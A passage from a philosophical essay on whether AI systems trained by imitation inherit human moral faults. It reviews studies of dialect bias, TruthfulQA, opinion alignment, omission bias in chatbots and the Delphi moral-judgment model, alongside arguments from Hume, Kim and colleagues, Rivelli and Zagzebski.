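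Some of those new faults may come from post-training tools. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during preference training, often score texts in African American Language lower than other texts. The dialect is also rare in the text base models learn from, making up as little as 0.007% of the documents in one major dataset, so what a model learns about its speakers may come largely from what other people have written about them.

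Two years after Hofmann's paper, researchers were still finding the prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of paired tweets, which gave the same message in two dialects, on 12 traits. The bias was stronger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated each one alone. The paper also proposes further training to make a model treat the two versions alike, and reports that this reduced the bias. That correction relied on the researchers' judgment that dialect shouldn't affect the ratings, which they couldn't have learned from the tweets.

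### Falsehoods that people repeat

If a misconception is common in the training text, a model that predicts the text well should repeat it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular false belief. One question is "What happens if you smash a mirror?", and the popular false answer is seven years of bad luck. They called false answers like this "imitative falsehoods" when a model gives them because the training objective rewards them. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for the human baseline, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

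The researchers wrote some of the questions by trying drafts on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropping those it usually got right, which could have made that model look worse. But larger models were also less truthful in families that played no part in that selection. The difficulty of the questions alone doesn't seem to explain the result either, because larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions of a similar form with no popular misconception behind them. This pattern would be expected if the larger models had learned both the facts and the misconceptions more thoroughly, and the wording of a question brought out the misconceptions.

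The finding comes from models that had little or no post-training. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that post-training improved its performance substantially. In this case, text prediction caused the fault and later training corrected much of it. It is difficult to say how much of the fault has been corrected in today's models, because the questions have been public since 2021 and the answers may be in the training data. The human baseline also doesn't show whether the early models exaggerated the misconceptions, because it measures how people do on a quiz, while the models were copying what people write.

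Developers can also correct a false belief about mirrors more easily than a moral error they share, because they can look up the right answer about mirrors and reward the model for giving it.

### Whose opinions the answers match

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities nine models gave to answers on about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys with the replies of 60 groups of Americans. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models had shifted toward the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. One of them gave Joe Biden more than 99% approval, far above his public approval rating.

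So post-training had changed whose views the answers resembled and had also removed most of the disagreement. A base model that gives one answer a 55% probability and another 45% roughly reproduces the split in a divided public. After preference training, a model may give nearly all the probability to one answer. This is similar to always choosing the most likely act, except that the training itself concentrated the probability, and the answer it favored may not have been the majority's.

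Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found a similar pattern in choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 broadly shared the human preferences for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in other respects. The most consistent difference was that the models tended to apply their preferences much more uncompromisingly than people did.

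Results like these need some caution. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined earlier tests and found that the way the options were presented had distorted the results. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter a model's answers. They concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgments of language models don't stand. This criticism applies most to studies that used a single wording and least to those that deliberately varied it.

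### The preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by failing to act. People dispute whether this is always an error, since many moral theories treat killing as worse than letting die. The term "bias" is easier to defend when someone prefers inaction however the choice is set up, even if inaction leads to opposite results in different versions of the choice.

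*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared chatbots with people. In the first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and several chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered the same 22 moral dilemmas. Thirteen set a moral rule against the greater good, such as whether to blow the whistle, and nine set self-interest against the good of the group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The chatbots preferred inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most of the models leaned toward "no" whichever action it stood for, and people didn't. Both results held in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit.

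In the dilemmas about self-interest, the models were more altruistic than the participants, so human selfishness seems to be absent, or at least weaker, in the models. This may be weak evidence about conduct, since a model that recommends giving money away has none to lose. People didn't have the bias toward "no", so the models can't have copied it from the way people answer such questions. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), a press account of the work, reports that people showed neither bias on the Reddit dilemmas. If so, it is inaccurate to say that the models "amplified" human biases there.

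*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test, with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version, the question is whether you will have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Someone who wants the deer's suffering ended should answer yes and then no, and someone opposed to killing it should answer no and then yes. Answering no both times means choosing inaction, although the deer lives in one version and dies in the other. The paper reports the share of pairs in which models from three open families answered no both times.

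| Model family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B and 27B) | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B and 27B) | 27.4% | 16.5% |

The letter B stands for billions of adjustable numbers in the model. In each family the larger version was less biased, the reverse of the early TruthfulQA result. Of the two closed models, GPT-4o-mini reached 45.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 6.3%. Gemini made the opposite error in 22.7% of the pairs, choosing action in both versions. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the omission bias but sometimes increased the opposite error.

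These percentages probably overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which five simulated philosophers disagreed. The eight models' average rate was about 30% on these scenarios, but about 17% on a random sample of all the scenarios written for the study. Because "no" means inaction in both halves of every pair, a model that tends to say "no" regardless of the question gets the same score as one that prefers inaction. Cheung and colleagues found both tendencies in chatbots. The test also had no human participants, so it can't show whether 11% or 55% is more than people would score.

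Not all chatbots show this reluctance to act. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, said yes 99.2% of the time. In the footbridge version, where saving the group requires pushing a man onto the tracks, GPT-4o never said yes and o1-mini said yes 40.1% of the time.

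Both models were still much more willing to pull the lever than to push the man, as people are. *A moral Turing test* found the same effect of wording and setting, called the moral framing effect, in two early versions of GPT-3.5. This human trait therefore seems to have persisted through several generations of training, while the overall willingness to act varied greatly. Philosophers disagree about whether the trait is a fault, since pushing a man uses him as a means in a way that pulling a lever may not.

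### Comparing base models with chatbots

To find out where the omission bias came from, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the chat version showed both biases strongly. Neither bias appeared in the version trained only to predict text, or in Centaur, a version that researchers had trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbots. Centaur strengthens their case because it had learned from human decisions more directly than the other two versions, yet didn't show the chatbot's bias against acting.

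However, the conclusion rests on one family of models, and a base model can fail to show a human bias without being free of it. If it hardly follows the question, its answers will be close to random and no preference will appear. In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024), a study of simple two-player games, the base version of Llama 3 8B chose mostly according to the order in which the prompt listed the options. Fine-tuning weakened its biases on average and made it responsive to hints in the prompt about preferred behavior, which had not affected the base version.

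Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, approached the question by swapping the data. They tested for 32 cognitive biases, mostly with tests that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Each test compares a neutral question with one that contains something irrelevant. In the anchoring test, for instance, the neutral version asks how much of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether it will be more than 74%. A positive score, up to 1, means the model shifted the way people do, and a negative score means it shifted the opposite way. The table gives the scores of two open models on three of the biases. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

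| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Nearly all the base models' bias scores are close to zero, so someone who compared only base and fine-tuned versions would conclude that fine-tuning caused the biases. Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each base model on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times each with different random settings. Across the 32 biases, models that shared a base resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the instruction data had supplied the biases. Tests on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned supported the same conclusion.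 Itzhak and colleagues infer that training on text prediction gives a model a hidden disposition toward these biases, which fine-tuning reveals and modifies.

That could be true of omission bias too. The base version of Llama 3.1 may have shown no preference for inaction and still have determined how the model would respond to chat training. Researchers could test this directly by swapping the chat data of two base models and measuring omission bias after training.

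Itzhak's result doesn't show that the models copied their biases from people, though. The two base models differ in size and design as well as in training text, and the experiment counts all of these differences as pretraining. After fine-tuning, OLMo's scores for the certainty effect and for valid arguments were negative, the opposite of the human pattern, while T5's were positive. Both models had trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so if they had simply picked up human biases from it, their scores should have had the same sign.

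The evidence for premise 3 is therefore strongest for prejudices in word associations and dialect, which appear in systems trained only on text, and for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. It is weakest for the omission bias, where the visible fault appeared with post-training. But post-training also draws on people, who write example replies and rate answers. Maier, one of Cheung's coauthors, told Dolan that training chatbots toward what a company and its users considered good behavior had induced the biases, and that such ratings can't be relied on to catch them. A rater who sees one cautious answer at a time can't tell that the model would have given the opposite advice if someone had reversed the question.

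## Whether what people do can show what a machine ought to do

A system can copy a human fault without anyone having decided that the fault is acceptable. Premise 4 of the objection nearly contradicts this, since it implies that using imitation without a correction treats existing conduct as the standard. Whether the charge is fair depends on whether facts about what people do can establish what a machine ought to do, and on what it means for a designer to be committed to a standard.

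### From "is" to "ought"

In the eighteenth century, David Hume noticed that writers on morals would describe how things are and then, without explanation, begin to state how they ought to be. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) apply his point to machines that learn their values by imitation. Their example of the mistake, which they call the naturalistic fallacy, is the argument that few people tell the truth, and therefore not telling the truth is ethical. The conclusion doesn't follow, because how common something is and whether it is right are separate questions. Following the philosopher Daniel Singer, they hold that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a "relevantly normative" conclusion, where a normative statement is one that guides or evaluates action, such as "lying is unethical."

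The word "relevantly" excludes some logically valid inferences. For example, "few people tell the truth" implies that either not everyone is a truth-teller or deception is ethical, since an either-or statement is true whenever one half of it is. But the premise doesn't support the moral half of this conclusion. Kim and colleagues therefore count only conclusions that the premises ground. Their rule is that if premises fully ground a normative conclusion, at least one of them must be normative.

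On this account, the statement "Many people find deception to be unethical" is descriptive, because it only reports an opinion about ethics. A record of people's moral opinions is therefore descriptive, just as a record of their conduct is, and a designer who trains a machine on those opinions still needs a separate normative premise to conclude what the machine ought to do.

Training isn't an argument, so it can't contain the fallacy. The program that trained the dishwasher robot adjusted numbers until the loss stopped falling, and no step in that process was a claim that the pan belongs over the spray arm. Only a person can make the mistake, by giving the operator's habits as the reason the robot's way of loading is correct.

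### Mimetic and anchored alignment

In what Kim and colleagues call mimetic value alignment, a machine gets its values by imitating human activity. They count survey answers and talk about values as human activity, along with behavior. In anchored value alignment, designers tie the machine's behavior to things valuable in themselves, such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one might always be honest, with familiar exceptions such as lying to a gunman who asks where your spouse is. Hybrid designs use both approaches.

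Kim and colleagues' best-known mimetic case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and that learned from the people who wrote to it. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it started to reply in the same way, and Microsoft shut it down. Kim and colleagues think Tay is a prime example of the harm the fallacy does. But nobody at Microsoft seems to have reasoned that Tay should be racist because its users were, and the users were hardly a fair sample of how people talk. Tay shows how much a chatbot's behavior depends on the examples it learns from, which is a different problem from the fallacy.

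Amazon's program for reviewing job applicants' résumés is a better example. According to Kim and colleagues, the data came mostly from men, the program's predictions favored characteristics associated with men, and Amazon halted the project when it realized this. Amazon wanted the program to discover talent, so its developers presumably assumed that the data showed what talent looks like. EUIdeas' *AI, Hume and a guillotine* makes the same complaint about algorithms that rank professors or evaluate high-school applications. A machine that learns from the status quo will entrench the norms behind it, which is a problem wherever the aim is reform.

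Copying people sometimes produces good behavior. Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians who did so. Kim and colleagues remark that on a crowded New York street, the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled everyone. They classify the actual wheelchair as a hybrid because Johnson and Kuipers had provided a setting where people behaved well. Olson, an AI researcher at Northwestern University, argues that moral beliefs a machine acquires purely from examples depend entirely on its training data, so if they are true, it is by "epistemic luck".

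Inferring people's goals instead of copying their acts doesn't remove the problem. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, imagine an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent. Buying it leaves the agent $30 better off. Stealing it is worth $60, minus a penalty of 100 if the agent is caught, so stealing is the better choice whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. If the agent is trained by reinforcement learning, it will then learn to steal, and a second machine that infers the first one's goals from its behavior will learn to steal too.

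Researchers have used the Moral Machine survey, with its 30 million answers about self-driving cars, both to describe moral decisions and to prescribe them. One group modeled how people decide in the survey's dilemmas and took care not to present the model as a guide to what cars should do. Another group, Noothigattu and colleagues, turned the answers into a voting system that picks the car's action. It uses the Borda count, in which voters rank the options and each option earns points according to its rank. Kim and colleagues spell out the argument behind this system. People gave one option the most points, the option with the most points is the right thing to do, and so that option is right. The argument is valid because its second premise is normative, but they doubt that premise, citing an 1838 vote in Pennsylvania that went 77 to 45 in favor of denying Black men the right to vote.

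### "Machines ought to have our values"

The strongest objection is that designers can supply the missing premise that machines ought to have our values. If they ought to, and the record of what people do shows what our values are, then it also shows what values machines ought to have. Kim and colleagues accept that this argument is valid but reject the added premise for two reasons. Most people cheat by a small but significant amount, which would cause harm if machines copied it. They also call the premise "ultimately self-defeating", because people know they will observe bad conduct as well as good, and so don't want the values they observe in others.

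The experiments that Gerlach and colleagues pooled support the claim about cheating. But this is an objection to the results of copying people, and it doesn't depend on Hume's argument. A defender of copying could agree that people cheat and propose removing the examples of cheating before training the machine. That would be a correction, so premise 4 wouldn't apply. The defender could also say that a machine that cheats as often as people do is still better than any other available machine, which may be false but isn't a logical mistake.

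The claim about other people's values is more interesting, but overstated. Kim and colleagues cite no evidence for it, and people do want some of the values they see in others, as when parents hold up a generous aunt as an example. People are selective, though, and to be selective they need some standard other than what everybody does.

Whether this makes the premise self-defeating depends on what "our values" means. If it means the values visible in our conduct, the premise implies that machines should adopt all of them without selection, which hardly anyone would do. If it means the values we hold, or would hold on reflection, the difficulty disappears, since someone who lies about a die roll may sincerely disapprove of lying. But in that case, conduct is unreliable evidence of our values, and a designer who wants machines to have them has a reason not to rely on copying what people do.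 Kim and colleagues' argument therefore succeeds against copying conduct, but a defender of imitation can still propose copying people's judgments.

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) gives a longer version of the argument that drops both answers. It asks instead what facts could justify the conclusion that machines ought to imitate our behavior perfectly. No facts could do so alone, so the original problem arises again. This argument proves too much, because the same objection applies to any moral premise, including the ones the paper recommends. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson would reply that their own principles rest on ethical theory and not on facts. A defender of imitation can say this too, and might argue, for example, that people are entitled to machines whose behavior they can predict. The 2021 version also makes the defender's premise easier to attack by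 adding "no matter what" and "perfectly", which few defenders would insist on.

It is still reasonable to demand a moral argument from anyone who defends an imitator's behavior, and pointing to the record of what people do isn't one. The 2021 paper concedes that learning from examples doesn't automatically commit the fallacy, particularly if ethical principles validate what the machine has learned.

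### What a designer is committed to

Critics sometimes express premise 4 as the claim that imitation involves an implicit commitment to existing conduct. This could be a prediction about what the system will do. It could be a logical claim that a designer who accepts certain things must accept the conduct as right or contradict herself. Or it could be an accusation that the designer approves of the conduct.

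The prediction does follow from the method. Under the conditions already described, and without later correction, the system will do what its demonstrators did, whatever its designer thinks about morals.

Training a model to imitate people's behavior doesn't imply approval of that behavior. Centaur, a language model that researchers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, is useful because it predicts those choices, including the foolish ones. If the same researchers had put Centaur in charge of criminal sentencing, we would judge them very differently, even though the training would have been identical. Any endorsement of the choices therefore has to come from how the researchers use the model.

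What a designer must logically accept depends on what else she believes. The company that trained a system on its past hiring decisions could give different reasons for letting the system choose the next employee. If the reason is that its managers choose well, the company is committed to their habit of passing over foreign names, and must either defend the habit or withdraw the reason. If the reason is that the system is cheaper and no worse than the managers, the company is committed only to the view that their standard is tolerable for now. That is still a disputable moral claim, but it is much weaker than the claim that the managers are right.

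So the choice of method alone supports only the prediction, and premise 4 is true if "treats as the standard" means no more than that. This doesn't excuse the designer. A landlord who rents out a flat knowing that its boiler leaks carbon monoxide is responsible for the harm it causes, even if he doesn't approve of that harm.

### Delphi, a machine trained on moral judgments

The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Delphi, the best-known attempt to have a machine learn morals from people's opinions. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced it, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives a later account. A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a short verdict. Its verdicts are that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child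 is wrong.

The researchers began with a version of Google's T5 language model that had 11 billion adjustable numbers and extra training on common-sense questions. They trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgments, which they call the Commonsense Norm Bank. Paid crowdworkers, most of them educated white Americans, had supplied the judgments. Many of the situations came from Reddit, especially a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault.

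On situations held back from training, Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without any examples in the prompt. The score measures resemblance, like the comparison in which Waymo's pure imitator beat a version that crashed less. If the crowdworkers were wrong about something and Delphi got it right, the test would count Delphi's answer as a mistake. The training loss would also penalize that answer. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula that such a system would presumably minimize, which is the behavioral cloning loss with judgments in place of acts. Premise 1 therefore applies to Delphi unchanged.

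Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts what their participants would judge. They published the Norm Bank "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness of those judgements". They add that learning from many people's views on simple cases reduces the need for researchers to use their own moral judgment, though it can't eliminate that need.

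Talat and colleagues reject this description. They argue that a moral judgment ranks possible states of the world by how desirable they are, so a system that produces such judgments is normative whatever its makers intend. They point out that the early paper called the Norm Bank a "moral textbook" for machines, which a descriptive model wouldn't need. They also find a contradiction in the praise for the data's diversity. Someone describing a population expects people to disagree, but a guide to conduct that includes all their disagreements will contradict itself. If the system settles disagreements by averaging, it will tend to favor the status quo, which in parts of Europe includes hostility to Roma.

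Talat and colleagues go too far when they say that giving a moral judgment is normative "regardless of context". A pollster who announces that 70% of Americans think something is wrong hasn't condemned it. Delphi's answers would have been similar reports if they had read "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong". But Delphi printed only "It's wrong", which reads as a ruling despite the website's warning not to use the outputs as advice. How Delphi is used matters more than how its answers are worded. Jiang and colleagues report that others have used it to steer agents in a text game away from harmful actions, and that they used it to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories. In these cases, a prediction about crowdworkers determines what a machine does or writes. That may well be an improvement, but anyone who argues that it is must also claim that the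 crowdworkers' judgments are good enough to act on.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", made by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, or about 105. When "have the right" was changed to "should have the right", it disagreed with only 0.2%, or about 16. The researchers take this to mean that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. The original wording is also ambiguous, because saying that people from North Korea "have the right to" some freedom could be a claim about justice or a false report of what their government allows. Under either explanation, Delphi had learned from human text that questions about what is and what should be often have different answers.

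But counting any disagreement as an error assumes that everyone should have all these rights, and the researchers didn't get this assumption from the crowdworkers. They then built an improved version, Delphi+, by collecting new judgments on questions from users of the public demo that Delphi had got wrong, including many about social justice. Delphi+ disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements. Crowdworkers again supplied the new judgments, but the researchers decided which gaps to fill, so Delphi+ is a hybrid in Kim and colleagues' terms.

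### Can more data close the gap?

In *The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle*, the philosopher Luca Rivelli (2025) argues that no amount of data could have let Delphi's makers avoid such choices. He extends Hume's gap to books on ethics. A model trained on them learns that "lying is wrong" tends to follow certain other words, which is a fact about what the books say. Because the books also disagree, designers who choose which moral theories go into the training data make the moral choice themselves. If they include every theory, the machine has no basis for preferring one to another.

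Rivelli also cites the no-free-lunch theorems of Wolpert and Macready, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method that does better than others on some problems must do worse on the rest, so successful learning depends on assumptions that suit the problem. Rivelli holds that in ethics, those assumptions are themselves ethical and people have to choose them.

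That last step is doubtful. The average in the theorems includes worlds without any order, where past observations don't help predict new ones. To predict human judgments in the actual world, it may be enough to assume that similar cases get similar verdicts. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of its training examples, starting from a model that Google hadn't built for ethics. Rivelli could reply that deciding which cases are similar, such as whether a pig is like a dog, is itself a moral question. But his conclusion requires a deliberate human choice, and Delphi seems to have learned its notion of similarity mostly from human text.

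Rivelli's example from medicine is more convincing. A hospital's program estimates each patient's chance of being seriously ill, and someone has to set the threshold above which it reports "high risk". Rivelli says that a high threshold, such as 0.80, puts economy ahead of safety. If p is the chance that the patient is ill, M the harm of missing an illness and F the harm of a false alarm, raising the alarm is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F. The break-even point is p = F/(F + M). Setting this to 0.80 gives F = 4M, so the hospital is acting as if a false alarm were four times as bad as a missed illness. It can learn from past cases how often each mistake happens, but not how bad each one is. Similarly, the data don't determine whether an imitator should sample from its probabilities or always take the most likely act, and that choice affects how often the machine lies.

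Rivelli adds an "ought-is gap", the difficulty of applying a general principle to a particular case. He thinks the people affected must have a say in how the principle is applied. He admits that this is the weakest part of his argument and that future machines might partly overcome the gap. He also considers the objection that there have been few attempts at the purely data-driven ethics he criticizes, and he defends his argument as a precaution. The objection also applies to premise 4, because the developers of today's chatbots deliberately make many corrections to what the base model learned.

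### When practice does settle the matter

On some questions, common practice helps determine what is right, as well as being evidence of it. If everyone on a path keeps to the right, you ought to keep right too, and if they all switched to the left, you ought to switch. This still depends on a principle, such as not getting in people's way, but you can't tell which side the principle requires until you know what others do, so the wheelchair had to learn the correct side from what people do.

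Kim and colleagues accept this and give an example from driving. In some countries, it is wrong to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic. In others, drivers on the main road expect it and make room, so it can be acceptable. Their own proposal uses facts about practice in the same way. It starts from an action plan, which consists of an agent's reasons C and the act A they are supposed to justify, and the plan has to pass this test:

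$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)\big)\wedge C(a)\wedge A(a)\Big)$$

In words, agent a must be able to believe, without being irrational, that everyone could adopt the plan while a's own reasons still hold and a still does the act. Suppose an ambulance driver plans to use the siren whenever it would make the trip faster, emergency or not. If all ambulance drivers did this, other drivers would start ignoring sirens, the siren would no longer save time, and the plan would fail the test. A machine could learn from data on human behavior whether drivers really would ignore sirens, but the test itself comes from moral theory.

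This proposal gives human data a clear role, but it restricts how a system can be built. Kim and colleagues say that any part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions must consist of explicit if-then rules. A language model that picks each word from learned probabilities has no such part, so the proposal can't apply to it directly.

An imitator also can't distinguish conventions from shared faults, because both appear in the record as things that most people do. A person can often distinguish them by imagining that everyone did the opposite. In a country that drives on the right, driving on the left would be fine if everyone switched, but taking bribes would still be unfair if every official did it. Some customs are mixed, like driving slightly over the limit with the rest of the traffic, which is safer partly because others do it. Still, much of what a language model learns is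 convention, including spelling, grammar and forms of address. Usage largely sets the standard for these, and copying it isn't a fault.

### Convictions as evidence

W. D. Ross, a British moral philosopher whom Kim and colleagues quote, called the convictions of thoughtful, educated people "the data of ethics", comparable to observations in science. If he is right, these convictions can be evidence for moral truths even though Hume's point rules out validly deducing moral truths from them. Evidence rarely works by deduction. A thermometer reading is a good reason to take a coat, even though it doesn't prove that it is cold outside. Just as we have to assume that the thermometer is reliable, Ross has to assume that thoughtful people's convictions tend to be right. That assumption is normative, but it is hard to do without, because someone who gave no weight to anybody's considered judgment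 would have little to reason from.

Michael and Susan Anderson built a system on this basis. Ethicists judged particular cases, and a learning program looked for a general principle that fitted the judgments. (Whether experts are the right people to ask is a separate question, taken up in the next section.)

But the comparison with science also counts against plain imitation. Scientists discard readings from broken instruments and correct for known errors, and sometimes a good theory leads them to reject an observation that everyone had trusted. Behavioral cloning treats every entry in the record as a target, including the mistaken ones. Jiang and colleagues face the same difficulty in their appeal to John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed finding moral principles by looking for patterns in many people's judgments of cases, and they present Delphi as carrying out that idea on a large scale.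 Rawls later added that principles of justice must be able to overrule judgments, just as judgments can overrule principles. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi does only half of this, since it learns from judgments but has no principles that can overrule them.

### If a whole society can't be wrong

A relativist has a more radical reply, which is that what is right in a society is whatever that society accepts. If so, a society can't be wrong about anything it agrees on, the shared and unrecognized errors in premise 2 don't exist, and a machine that has learned what people accept has learned what is right among them. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a universal belief of one age often becomes a "palpable" absurdity to the next. For the relativist, this describes a change of view, not the discovery of a mistake. But the relativist must also accept that the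 first people to condemn slavery in a society that accepted it were wrong at the time, and that our own society couldn't be committing a great wrong without noticing.

Relativism is also a philosophical claim that no record of behavior can establish. Societies disagree about morals, but one of them could still be mistaken. A designer who relies on relativism therefore adds a premise that doesn't come from the record, as everyone else in this debate does.

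Even if the relativist is right, her view supports imitation less than it first appears to. Her standard is what a society accepts, so managers who reject applicants with foreign names against their own principles would still be wrong, and so would a machine that copied them. She would also have to say which society counts. Delphi labels eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean, so by her standard Delphi is wrong. She would have to want Delphi retrained for every country that uses it, and again whenever opinion there changed.

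## Choosing better people to copy, or copying judgements instead of acts

According to Premise 3 of the objection, a system reproduces its demonstrators' errors unless something else corrects them. The most direct correction is to change the record before training starts. A developer who dislikes how used-car sellers talk can record only an honest seller, or delete the lies from the transcripts. She can also ask the sellers which answers they would want to hear as buyers, and train the system on those opinions instead of their sales talk.

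### Copying people we admire

Zagzebski's *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (2010) bases a moral theory on picking out good people and imitating them. She calls these people exemplars and defines the other moral concepts by pointing to them. A virtue is a trait we admire in an exemplar. A right act is the one an exemplar would think the balance of reasons favors, and a duty is an act an exemplar would feel guilty for not doing.

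The theory would be circular if it defined an exemplar as someone with the virtues. Zagzebski avoids this by borrowing an account of words like "gold" from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. For thousands of years nobody knew what distinguishes gold from other elements, but people could point to a sample and use the word to mean whatever is the same element as that. Similarly, she says, good people are people "like that". We find the samples through admiration and can study later what makes them good.

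If this works, engineers could train a machine on good conduct without first defining it. But Zagzebski admits that the comparison with gold is imperfect. We can't be wrong in thinking that most of what we call water is water, whereas a community could be so wrong about its exemplars that even its concept of the good is mistaken. She trusts admiration the way we trust memory, as a faculty that is generally reliable once we have reflected and heard other people's criticism. Birondo's review of Zagzebski's later book, *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017), likewise describes exemplars as the people we admire "upon reflection."

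Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, asks how admiration can be the foundation if we already need moral concepts to tell who deserves it. He adds that we admire people for many kinds of reasons and that admiration has a dark side. A slaveholding society may sincerely admire its most courteous planters, and may still admire them after reflection if everyone reflecting owns slaves. So choosing exemplars can let in the unrecognized errors of premise 2 as easily as sampling conduct at random.

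Zagzebski thinks admirable people are worth imitating only in the ways they are admirable, but behavioral cloning copies everything in the record. A model trained on all of a brave doctor's letters would learn her bad temper along with her courage, unless someone filtered the letters first. Zagzebski also notes that the right act for someone may be one that no exemplar would do, since no exemplar may ever have been in that person's circumstances. This is a bigger problem for a chatbot, because none of Zagzebski's examples (Confucius, Jesus and Francis of Assisi) had to answer questions from millions of strangers at once.

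### A machine that admires

*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) puts Zagzebski's theory into formal logic. The machine it describes chooses its own exemplars. It admires another agent's action if the action pleased it and it believes the action was good, and an agent whose actions it admires often enough becomes an exemplar. The machine then identifies and adopts the exemplar's traits, which are kinds of action the exemplar performs in several similar situations. If the exemplar is truthful with Jack and with Jill, for example, the machine learns to be truthful with everyone.

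An action counts as good if its value ν is above zero. For an event at time t, the definition amounts to

$$\nu=\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\big[G(y)-L(y)\big]$$

Here G(y) is the total worth, at a later time y, of the facts the event brings about, L(y) is the total worth of the facts it ends, and H is how far ahead the machine calculates. Both totals depend on a function μ, which gives the worth of each fact at each time. An act is therefore good when what it brings about is worth more than what it ends. This is the kind of calculation consequentialists use, although Govindarajulu and colleagues set out to formalize a rival theory. They also criticized another formal account of virtue, partly because nobody had shown that it differed from consequentialism.

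The machine needs μ to find exemplars, so it can't learn μ from them. Govindarajulu and colleagues list the source of these values among the questions for future work. In their simulation, an agent watches a market seller describe one new item and one old item accurately, and learns to describe items accurately too. But the researchers told the program that the seller was an exemplar. The trait the agent learned is also conditional, in that it says what it believes when saying so has positive value.

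Their definition of virtue shows how easily admiration can be left out. They define a virtue in words as a trait that at least n virtuous agents have, but the printed formula omits "virtuous" and requires only that n agents have the trait. This is presumably a slip, but taken literally, it would make any common vice a virtue.

### How ethicists behave

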